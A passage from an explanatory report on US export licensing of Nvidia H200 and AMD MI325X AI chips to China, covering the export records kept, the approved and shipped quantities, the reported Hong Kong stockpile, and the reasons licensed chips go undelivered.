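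If the carrier fails to deliver the chips, the exporter may send them again, or send identical ones, to the same consignee under the same license. The exporter must first give BIS evidence of the original export and the failed delivery. A single delivery of 200 chips can therefore produce two EEI filings for 200 chips each, which add up to 400.

The seller's invoice must include the chips' classification and a statement that the buyer may not resell them or send them elsewhere without US permission. It doesn't show that the chips were shipped, but a buyer with the invoice on file would find it hard to claim ignorance of the rules.

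### Customs entries abroad

When the chips arrive, the importer or its broker declares them to customs at the destination. If customs releases them, its record is good evidence that they entered that customs territory. A chip that travels through Hong Kong to Shenzhen may need two declarations, and only the second shows that it reached the mainland.

AES does not collect these foreign entries. The exporter may not see them either, particularly if a distributor handles the import. An American official who wants one has to get it from a company that kept a copy or from the foreign government, but Chinese customs officers seem to have little reason to help enforce US export controls.

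### Serial numbers

A serial number identifies a single chip, or more often a single circuit board or server, whereas every other record here describes a quantity of goods. If investigators find a chip in the wrong data center, they could use its serial number to trace it to the original sale.

That works only if the seller recorded which serial numbers went to which buyer. BIS requires serial numbers in the EEI for some firearms exports, and exporters of certain firearms must keep a record of the numbers. It has no similar general rule for AI chips. A chip exporter that lists serial numbers on a packing list must still keep the list, because it is a record of the sale. Warranty certificates, which might also list serial numbers, are exempt from this recordkeeping requirement.

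A seller may record a server's number without recording the eight chips inside. If the buyer removes the chips and sells them separately, that record no longer identifies them unless the server maker kept its own list of the chips.

### Two routes from Taiwan

EEI covers only goods that leave US territory. If Nvidia's Taiwan-made chips go straight from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia, nobody has to file EEI, even if the sale needs a BIS license.

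In that case AES deducts nothing. An exporter could deliver every chip its license covers and the balance in AES would still equal the license's full value, so an official who looked only at AES would conclude that nothing had shipped.

Other records of the sale would include the seller's documents, which it must keep if the chips are subject to the EAR, and customs declarations in Taiwan and Malaysia. But to get this information, BIS would have to request the records or make reporting a condition of the license.

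The licensed H200s for China went through the United States instead, because of the testing requirement and the 25% tariff. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

An H200 that travels this way leaves three records with the US government: an import entry when it arrives, a laboratory certificate, and an EEI filing when it departs. Officials could use these records to compare how many chips arrived with how many left. A large gap would mean that chips were still in the country or somebody had filed incorrectly.

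Matching an export to an earlier import is difficult because the EEI does not always require the import entry number. The filer must include it for goods that came through a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone, where importers can store goods before paying duty, but it is optional for goods that entered the country in the ordinary way. The exporter may also divide one import among several buyers.

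Even the seller's name may be missing. If a foreign company or a customs broker officially imported the chips, and the chips leave unchanged within 30 days, the filer must list the broker as the American party to the sale. Those chips would appear in an AES search by license number but not in a search for Nvidia's name.

The route through the United States therefore gives officials good evidence of export. Neither route gives them an automatic record of delivery.

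### Why public trade statistics can't fill the gap

The Census Bureau publishes totals from EEI filings, but not the filings themselves. The eCFR's *General Administrative Provisions* make EEI confidential and allow federal agencies to use it for official purposes, such as enforcement and statistics. An exporter can get a copy of its own filings, but it may not give the official version to journalists, researchers or foreign governments. It can still use its own business records to announce how many chips it has shipped.

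EEI is confidential, but the Secretary of Commerce can release it after deciding that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Ocean cargo manifest data can also become public, although shippers may ask to keep their names and addresses out. These manifests are of little use for tracking AI chips, which usually travel by air because they are light and expensive.

In November 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from license applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the act. EconoTimes reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". The public cannot check that label against the EEI filings,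 which remain confidential.

The published totals are a poor substitute, mainly because customs codes describe broad types of goods. They separate integrated circuits from computer parts and complete computers, but they do not identify the H200 or follow BIS's performance thresholds. The code can also depend on whether the exporter ships bare chips, circuit boards or finished servers.

Export values are hard to convert into chip counts when the chips ship inside servers. Suppose, using invented prices, that the statistics show $300 million in exports, all of it H200 servers that cost $300,000 each and hold eight chips. That is 1,000 servers and 8,000 chips, but an analyst who divides the total by a chip price of $30,000 would get 10,000 chips. A real calculation would be harder, because the same customs code would also include servers with other AI chips or none.

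An H200 from Taiwan that is routed through the United States and tested there counts as a foreign good when it leaves, because testing does not make it an American product. Figures that cover only exports of domestic goods therefore omit it. In Taiwan's statistics, the same chip could appear as an export to the United States, so an analyst might wrongly add it to the American supply.

Trade statistics can still rule out some large claims. A claim that exporters sent 100,000 H200s from the United States to China in one month, at $30,000 each, implies about $3 billion in exports. An analyst can add up that month's exports to the mainland and Hong Kong under every code that could include the chips. If the total is well below $3 billion, either the claim or the filings are wrong. A total above $3 billion would not confirm the claim, because other goods could account for it.

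### One shipment of 200 chips

Suppose the exporter in the earlier hypothetical license example ships a first batch of 200 H200s, worth $6 million. As before, a Hong Kong distributor receives the chips for a cloud company in Shenzhen. Everyone is honest, and the paperwork is accurate.

| Day | What happens | Record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chips reach the United States from Taiwan | Import entry and tariff payment | US customs, importer |
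| 8 | A laboratory tests a sample | Test certificate | Laboratory, exporter, BIS |
| 10 | The exporter declares the shipment | EEI filing; AES reports $24 million left on the license | Exporter, US agencies |
| 10 | The flight leaves for Hong Kong | Air waybill and manifest | Airline, exporter, US customs |
| 11 | The distributor receives 200 chips | Hong Kong import declaration and signed receipt | Hong Kong customs, distributor, exporter |
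| 30 | 150 chips clear mainland customs | Mainland import declaration | Chinese customs, importer |
| 31 | The cloud company receives 150 chips | Delivery receipt | Distributor, cloud company |
| 45 | The cloud company starts 12 servers with 96 chips | Equipment inventory | Cloud company |

The US government receives no automatic records of the shipment after day 10. On day 45, AES still shows one export worth $6 million and $24 million left on the license, just as it did when the flight left. But by then, 50 chips are in Hong Kong, 54 are in crates at the cloud company and 96 are running.

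The exporter's records extend one day further, to the distributor's receipt. They extend to day 31 only if the distributor forwards the cloud company's receipt. The exporter may well want that receipt in case BIS asks for it, but the January rule does not require the distributor to send it.

A reporting condition in the license could extend BIS's records to day 31, or to day 45 if BIS asked which chips were running. Without that condition, BIS would have to request the records from the companies or visit the site. The public would see none of these records, only a monthly total that could be much larger than the $6 million it includes.

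## How many H200 and MI325X chips were licensed for China, and how many were shipped?

By May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China and marked them in its records as "Approved, not shipped." Nvidia shipped some H200s after that date, but reporters still could not establish how many when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records on November 19.

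The later evidence is indirect and conflicting. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales suggests that it sold tens of thousands of chips, or perhaps a little over 100,000. Anonymous sources told Reuters that about 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong.

### What the tables record

The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. J News Network puts the exact number at 3,444,160 and says that the approvals came from 21 applications. The approval rate is therefore:

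879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 = 25.5%

The 25.5% figure is a share of chips, so it isn't comparable with the 85% of all applications that BIS approved in fiscal year 2023. BIS could approve every application and still reach 25.5% by cutting the quantities.

BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips, since some may have been in applications it was still reviewing or had returned without action. The requests may also overlap, because Nvidia and AMD both sought to supply Tencent and ByteDance. If a buyer wanted 100,000 chips and would take them from either company, the two applications would add up to 200,000. An exporter that expects BIS to cut its request also has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

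The tables were more than six months old when the committee published them. "Approved, not shipped" was the status on May 11, so it doesn't contradict Nvidia's November statement that it had made "limited shipments", all legal and authorized by BIS.

### Approvals by buyer and chipmaker

EconoTimes lists nine approvals, which cover seven corporate groups. Two of AMD's approvals were for wholly owned subsidiaries, ByteDance's Beijing Zitiao Network Technology and Tencent's Oriental Power Holdings. The table counts them with their parent companies.

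| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total | Named by the committee as on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu (search engine) | 43,000 | | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | | 4,000 | Yes |
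| Subtotal | 272,000 | 300,000 | 572,000 | |
| Other approvals | Unknown | Unknown | 307,868 | |
| Total | | | 879,868 | |

The press accounts don't break down the remaining 307,868 chips, more than a third of the total, by company. Depending on how those were split, Nvidia's approvals covered between 272,000 and 579,868 chips, and AMD's between 300,000 and 607,868.

Nvidia's true total is probably well above its minimum. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The table above lists only five buyers of Nvidia chips. The other five could account for much of the 307,868, or they could have small licenses like BYD's.

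Nvidia's applications also named Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, which the committee singled out. Committee chairman Brian Mast described Maginfra and New Matrix as fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. He said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms", which leaves open whether BIS did. According to Inquisitr, the committee found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. These are the applicants' own ratings, so they are weak evidence about the buyers.

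### Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list of firms that it considers Chinese military companies. It is separate from BIS's Entity List. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list. Their approvals add up to 272,000 chips:

272,000 ÷ 879,868 = 30.9%

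The Pentagon-listed companies' total matches Nvidia's minimum by coincidence. It includes 75,000 AMD chips for Tencent's subsidiary and leaves out ByteDance's 75,000 Nvidia chips.

The share would be higher if any buyer of the other 307,868 chips were also on the list. Excluding the Tencent subsidiary would lower it to 22.4%, but there is little reason to do so because Tencent wholly owns the company. A bigger problem is that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law. So 30.9% is the share for companies on the list when the committee published the records, and the share for companies already listed when their licenses were approved was lower.

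Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. That percentage is correct for approvals, not shipments. On May 11 the records showed no shipments, and the later shipments could have gone to a very different mix of buyers. Companies on the list would have two-thirds of the deliveries if Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had each received 10,000 chips and nobody else had received any, but they would have none if only ByteDance had received chips.

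McGuire also said the share raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the national security risks. This criticism is weaker for the firms that the Pentagon listed later, because BIS could not yet have found them on the list. But the January rule required exporters to confirm that the chips were not for military use, whether or not the buyer was listed. BIS would have needed to examine that claim for every buyer, including Alibaba.

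Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst who took the approval rate as a sign of restraint, also said the approvals were "not that many" and called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" next to the size of the market. The second remark is fair as a description of Nvidia's business, since its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion it reported in data center revenue. But it doesn't necessarily apply to the approvals, because BIS had permitted far more than Nvidia sold, and exporters could have used the rest of those licenses later.

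### What happened after May 11

In late August, Nvidia disclosed its first H200 shipments to China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the chips left in the quarter that ended on July 26. If the label in the BIS tables was accurate, the first shipment came between May 11 and July 26. This is consistent with Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony that shipments had begun but were very few.

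The first shipments brought in less than 1% of that quarter's $89 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million.

Nvidia then told investors that it expected $108 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data center chips in China. It took in $115.8 billion that quarter, which ended on October 25. Licensed sales to China accounted for $2.4 billion, almost a third of the amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast. A forecast of no China revenue is therefore a poor guide to whether Nvidia will ship chips there.

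Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, November 6, 2026). Three people said China had let in some chips in recent months, and one of them said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

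The stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources, and the figure of 10,000 per company comes from one anonymous source. Nvidia, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions.

On November 17, Colette Kress announced Nvidia's halt in shipments to China and disclosed the $2.4 billion in sales. Two days later, the committee published the tables from May. Someone who read only that week's headlines might have thought Nvidia stopped before shipping anything.

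AMD said it complies with export law but gave no shipment figures. All the evidence after May 11 concerns Nvidia, so there is no basis for estimating how many of AMD's 300,000 or more approved chips left the United States.

### How many chips would $2.4 billion buy?

Kress gave the sales in dollars. Converting them into a number of chips requires Nvidia's price, but the only prices in the news reports come from China's unofficial market. Reuters' source said an eight-chip H200 server was on offer for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier.

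AsiaOne converts 6 million yuan to 1.15 million Singapore dollars. At the exchange rate it used for Nvidia's revenue, this is about $920,000 per server, or $115,000 per chip. A year earlier, the price was about a third of that, or $38,000 per chip.

Both prices are probably too high, because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and the reseller takes a profit. A price that is too high makes the estimated number of chips too low, so the last row of the table uses half the older price, which is an assumption and not a reported figure.

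| Price per chip | Where the price comes from | Chips for $2.4 billion | Chips for both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 | Unofficial server price, October 2026 | 21,000 | Under 29,000 |
| $38,000 | Unofficial server price a year earlier | 63,000 | Under 86,000 |
| $19,000 | Half of the older price (assumed) | 125,000 | Under 172,000 |

The last column adds the earlier quarter's sales, which were below $890 million. The first row is the least useful because the October price reflects a shortage in China, and Nvidia had no reason to charge licensed buyers what a smuggler would.

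The revenue may also include products other than the H200. Kress referred to licensed Hopper data center products, which could include the H20, a weaker chip of the same generation that Nvidia designed for China. Any H20 sales in the $2.4 billion would reduce the amount that came from H200s.

The middle row fits reasonably well with what Reuters heard about deliveries. If "several" internet companies means three to six, they obtained 30,000 to 60,000 chips in total, and the revenue would cover about 63,000. The match is not strong evidence, because it depends on an unofficial price and one anonymous source.

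### Does the Hong Kong figure fit?

Nvidia's revenue is too low for it to have already sold the stockpiled chips, and showing this doesn't require knowing their price. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 per chip, and adding the most that Nvidia could have earned in the earlier quarter raises this only to about $5,500. Even at the assumed price of $19,000, the chips would have brought in $11.4 billion, more than three times Nvidia's licensed sales in the two quarters combined.

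Even if Kress's "China" left out Hong Kong, Nvidia's sales to customers in both places appear too small to cover the stockpile as well as the other products they were buying. Inquisitr reports that these customers accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue. If that share is for the same quarter, it comes to about $11 billion, or roughly $18,000 for each chip in the stockpile. That is a believable price, but it would leave no revenue for other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that export rules allow. Because Nvidia's total sales to Chinese customers include such products, they should not be used as a measure of licensed chips.

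The second comparison is with the licenses. Chips sent to Hong Kong count against the licenses for China, so the stockpile should be no larger than Nvidia's approvals:

| Quantity | H200s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia approvals with a named buyer, May 11 | 272,000 |
| The most Nvidia could have had approved, May 11 | 579,868 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Hong Kong stock plus reported deliveries to the mainland | About 630,000 to 660,000 |

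The stockpile is more than double the approvals that have a named buyer. It is only about 20,000 above the maximum of about 580,000, which a source could easily have rounded up to 600,000. That explanation requires all 307,868 unexplained chips to be H200s, and Nvidia to have shipped nearly all of them. The chips that reached the mainland also count toward the approved quantity, so with 30,000 there, the licenses from May would allow at most about 550,000 in Hong Kong.

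If Kessler was right that very few chips had left by July, Nvidia must have sent almost all of the 600,000 in under four months, or more than 35,000 a week. Nvidia sells enough chips to make this possible. The total is harder to reconcile with the company's description of its shipments as limited, because 600,000 chips would be 68% of all the chips BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May.

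### Possible explanations

The stockpile looks too large for the licenses, and the revenue looks too low for a stockpile of that size. Some explanations would account for only one of these discrepancies.

- **Later licenses.** BIS may have approved more H200s after May 11. The Information's sources described pressure to speed up approvals in the months before November, which makes this plausible, but there is no published total for that period. More licenses would make room for the stockpile without explaining the missing revenue.
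- **Unsold inventory.** Nvidia may have sent chips to a warehouse or distributor in Hong Kong while still owning them. It would then have shipped them without earning anything yet. This explains the low revenue, but the chips would still count against the licenses.
- **Timing of revenue.** A seller normally records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, and depending on the contract, that could be when the chips reach the mainland. Nvidia would then record most of the sales later. Its latest forecast includes no licensed Hopper sales to China, which counts slightly against this, but its previous forecast didn't either.
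- **Chips from outside the licensing program.** Other companies may have bought H200s elsewhere and moved them to Hong Kong without a license. Nvidia would have recorded those sales under another country, so this could close both gaps. However, Reuters' sources said that only small quantities had traveled through intermediaries and indirect routes.
- **An error by the sources.** The two people may have been repeating a number of chips ordered or licensed, not a count of chips in warehouses. The most that BIS could have approved for Nvidia by May 11 is close to 600,000, so someone who knew that total and assumed that all the chips had left could have arrived at the reported figure. This would also close both gaps, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

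Later licenses combined with unsold inventory could explain all the figures, but a mistaken stockpile estimate could too. There is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations.

The Commerce Department has better evidence because it can search export declarations for shipments of anything close to 600,000 chips. Senators will soon have a chance to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about those records. AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that he is due to face questions about the sales.

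### The best figure for each quantity

The ranges below are calculations from the reported figures.

| Quantity | Best figure | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips requested | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 11, 2026 | J News Network |
| Chips approved | 879,868 | May 11, 2026 | Inquisitr |
| Nvidia chips approved | 272,000 to 579,868 | May 11, 2026 | Calculated from EconoTimes |
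| AMD chips approved | 300,000 to 607,868 | May 11, 2026 | Calculated from EconoTimes |
| Chips approved for companies now on the Pentagon's list | At least 272,000 (30.9%) | May 11, 2026 | Calculated from Inquisitr |
| Chips shipped by the date of the tables | None recorded | May 11, 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Revenue from the first H200 shipments | Under $890 million | Quarter ended July 26, 2026 | Calculated from Stan |
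| Revenue from licensed Hopper sales to China | $2.4 billion | Quarter ended October 25, 2026 | AsiaOne |
| H200s that this $2.4 billion could represent | 21,000 to 125,000 | Quarter ended October 25, 2026 | Calculated from AsiaOne, with an assumed lowest price |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 (two anonymous sources) | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| H200s delivered to mainland companies | About 10,000 each for several firms (one anonymous source) | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
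| MI325Xs shipped | Unknown | | |
| Licensed chips installed | Unknown | | |

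## Why do licensed chips go undelivered?

In February 2026, the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small quantities of H200 chips to certain Chinese customers. Nvidia soon told investors in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* that it had earned nothing from H200 licenses and did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China".

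Chinese import policy seems to have been the main obstacle for the H200, but a licensed sale can also fail for other reasons. The seller or buyer may reject the license terms, the chips may be in short supply, the buyer may lack power or space for them, or the seller may stop shipping.

### China's import permission

Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* on July 9 that Beijing had restricted Chinese firms from buying H200 chips for months after Washington allowed their sale. One unnamed source said the government now planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. The Information had reported the day before that officials had told ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek to expect approvals too. Each company would have to explain why it needed Nvidia's chip instead of a Chinese one.

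According to the same report by The Information, which AsiaOne summarizes, the chips would be for training AI models, and total approvals could be fewer than 200,000. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running a finished model).

By May 11, BIS had approved at least 272,000 Nvidia chips for China. If the Chinese limit was real and covered all buyers, at least 72,000 of those chips could not enter the mainland.

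The true shortfall could be much larger, because a chip needs permission from both governments for the same buyer. DeepSeek, for example, is not among the buyers named in press accounts of the US records. For each company, the number of chips that can legally reach the mainland is the smaller of its US approval and its Chinese permit. This invented example shows how little two large totals may overlap:

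| Buyer | US approval | Chinese permit | Chips that can enter the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Company B | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Company C | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 79,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The first reported deliveries to named companies came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that each company had received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase individually. For each company, 10,000 chips would be about 13% of the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May.

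In November, Reuters' source gave the same figure, 10,000 chips per company, for several internet companies. The two reports may share a source. If both are accurate and the companies in the Reuters report included ByteDance and Tencent, neither of those two received many more chips between August and November.

Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia confirmed its first shipments in August. By contrast, the details of China's policy come almost entirely from unnamed people. China's planning agency and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Reuters' questions about the policy. The anonymous reports are consistent with the small shipments that Kessler and Nvidia described, but a lack of orders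 would also explain why shipments were small.

Beijing's motives are even less certain. Reuters attributes the restrictions to concern about dependence on American technology. Analysts told Feng that limited imports were probably a compromise to ease a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. This plausibly explains why Beijing would let in some chips but not many. However, Beijing might also have limited imports to gain leverage in trade talks, which would produce the same pattern of deliveries.

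### Directing chips to Hong Kong

The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted most of each company's US-licensed chips kept off the mainland, and that regulators were directing buyers toward Hong Kong. It's unclear how binding this was. The Tom's Hardware article says in its text that Beijing "wants" the chips kept out, but its headline says they "must" stay in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also uses "must". A regulator can relax an informal instruction more easily than a published rule, so the chips might be stuck for longer if this is a published rule.

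The newspaper reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but the largest approvals listed in press accounts were for 75,000 Nvidia chips each. BIS may have approved more after May, or the sources may have been giving a rough upper limit.

Sending the chips to Hong Kong may not require a new US license, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. ByteDance could receive chips at a Hong Kong data center under a license that lists a mainland address, unless a license condition forbids it.

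But Hong Kong may not have enough electricity for them. Tom's Hardware says in its headline that the territory can't power the chips. If ByteDance kept 65,000 of its 75,000 approved chips there, they could draw up to 45.5 megawatts:

65,000 × 700 watts = 45.5 megawatts

The roughly 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong could draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. But Reuters' sources described the chips as awaiting shipment to the mainland, so their owners may never have planned to run them in Hong Kong.

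A power shortage does not always prevent delivery, because ByteDance could keep the chips in its own warehouse until it finds a data center.

Customers elsewhere face similar limits. Nvidia warns investors that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could delay its customers' projects, and that adding energy capacity takes years. This warning covers its whole market, so it doesn't show that any particular Chinese buyer lacked power.

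### Production

Nvidia's manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months, so a buyer could wait a year for chips after the license arrives. In August 2026, the company also warned of memory component shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). The January rule forbids filling Chinese orders in a way that delays American ones, and a shortage makes such delays more likely.

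But by August, production does not seem to have been holding up H200 deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 of the chips, built largely for Chinese customers. If so, Nvidia had more than twice as many as Beijing reportedly planned to let in. The report also makes it more plausible that Nvidia still owned many of the chips later reported to be in Hong Kong, which would help explain why its revenue was so low.

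There is no similar inventory figure for AMD, so a production shortage remains a possible explanation for its unshipped MI325Xs.

### License terms

A license can also go unused because one of the companies rejects its conditions. For the H200, the most visible burdens were testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, so neither burden made sales impossible.

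The conditions on buyers could be a bigger problem. A Chinese cloud company might not want the US government to have a list of its foreign customers, or to accept limits on sharing model weights. Chinese regulators might also object. But a buyer can drop a deal without announcing it, and outsiders would see only an unused license.

### Nvidia's November halt

On November 17, acting chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products, the family that includes the H200, to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports.

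News outlets, including CBS News in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026), presented this as Nvidia's decision. That may be right, but Kress's statement would also be true if Nvidia had filled every order that China would let in and had nothing left to send.

Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, came closer to giving a reason when he said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The remark is general and could refer to Washington, Beijing or both.

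The timing supports at least two explanations. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang the week before, and CBS News describes Nvidia's China sales as under heightened scrutiny after his departure, so the company may have wanted to avoid political trouble at home. But Reuters had reported eleven days earlier that Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports, so Nvidia might have stopped even without pressure in Washington.

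A seller that halts shipments keeps its licenses, so Nvidia could resume shipping while its licenses remain valid. Its forecast of no licensed Hopper sales to China is weak evidence that shipments won't resume, because its previous forecast of no such revenue was wrong.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments.

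The Commerce Department later promised to approve licenses, but Nvidia made no official deliveries to China in the May-to-July quarter, according to Heise's *Nvidia grows even without official China deliveries*. On August 27, Kress said some Chinese customers now had licenses, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she also said US officials expected 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it.

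Nvidia therefore had a license, but the payment term was unwritten. It warned in a filing that a request for a share of its revenue "may subject us to litigation" and raise its costs (Fortune, 2025). However, Kress left H20 sales out of the forecast because of "geopolitical issues", not the payment. She said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20 chips in the next quarter if those issues eased, and more if it had more orders.

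Meanwhile, China was discouraging purchases. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Bloomberg cited unnamed people for this guidance, whereas the summons is officially documented.

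In November, Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of the call by VectorShift, a software company.

| H20 figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charge for excess inventory and commitments | $4.5 billion |
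| Possible sales in the August to October 2025 quarter | $2 billion to $5 billion |
| Actual sales in that quarter | About $50 million |
| Revenue under the August licenses, as given in the annual report | About $60 million |
| Sales to one unrestricted customer outside China, May to July 2025 | About $650 million |

The $60 million annual figure is 1.2% to 3% of what Kress had said Nvidia could ship in a single quarter. Production was not the problem, since Nvidia had excess inventory and sold more than ten times as much to one customer outside China.

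The 15% revenue share is also a poor explanation for the missing orders. Nvidia, not its customers, would have owed the money, although Nvidia could have raised prices to cover it. On $60 million of sales, the share would be only $9 million. Uncertainty about the share may have delayed the first shipments in August, but Kress's explanation in November was about demand.

The H20 and H200 failed to reach Chinese buyers for somewhat different reasons. Buyers placed few H20 orders, perhaps because officials told them not to. Companies seem to have wanted more H200s than officials would admit. Unofficial H200 server prices rose threefold, which is hard to explain if buyers had lost interest.

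### Announced and licensed chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because both governments want to import American AI chips, so any shortfall in deliveries there probably has little to do with import permission.

In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Amazon's cloud business and the state-backed AI company Humain planned to deploy up to 150,000 accelerators in Saudi Arabia, according to VectorShift.

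The licenses were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Microsoft said that month that it had received licenses in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the Emirates. It had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licenses.

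| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or reported plans | 500,000 chips a year | Up to 150,000 chips |
| Licenses announced in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
| Microsoft's September 2025 licenses | 60,400 A100 equivalents | |
| Chips that Microsoft said it had in place | 21,500 A100 equivalents | |

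G42's license covers about 7% of the annual total in the Emirati plan. BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 93%, because companies build large data centers in phases and can apply for more licenses as they go. The plan also covered other buyers, such as American cloud companies. The Saudi figures are not directly comparable either, since Amazon could hold licenses of its own.

Of these figures, only Microsoft's 21,500 describes chips already in the Gulf. It measures computing power in A100 equivalents, and one newer chip equals several A100s, so Microsoft had fewer than 21,500 physical chips if any were newer models. All the figures date from 2025, so they don't show how many chips arrived during 2026.

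### What a US license record would reveal

Most of the causes of delay would leave a US license record unchanged:

| Cause | What the license record would show | Where to find better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller or buyer rejects a condition | The condition, but not the rejection | Correspondence between the companies |
| The chips are in short supply | Nothing | The seller's inventory and production schedule |
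| The destination refuses imports | Nothing | The buyer's import permit or a refusal letter |
| The buyer lacks power or space | Perhaps a site address, which may be out of date | Electricity and data center contracts |
| The seller stops shipping | Nothing | The seller's statements and internal decisions |
| BIS suspends or revokes the license | The suspension or revocation | The record itself |

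BIS might have a record of a rejected license condition if the exporter asked for different terms. BIS can also ask an exporter why it hasn't shipped, so officials may know more than their licensing database contains.

The shipping status in the records Congress published may also not show that China refused to import the chips. If Nvidia keeps the chips in the United States because China won't admit them, the license remains "Approved, not shipped". If Nvidia sends them to Hong Kong and China then refuses them entry to the mainland, the export declaration looks the same as for a completed sale.

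## How do US officials check who receives the chips and where they go?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can conduct end-use checks, which normally include an officer's visit to the foreign company. A pre-license check takes place before BIS approves a sale, and a post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have left.

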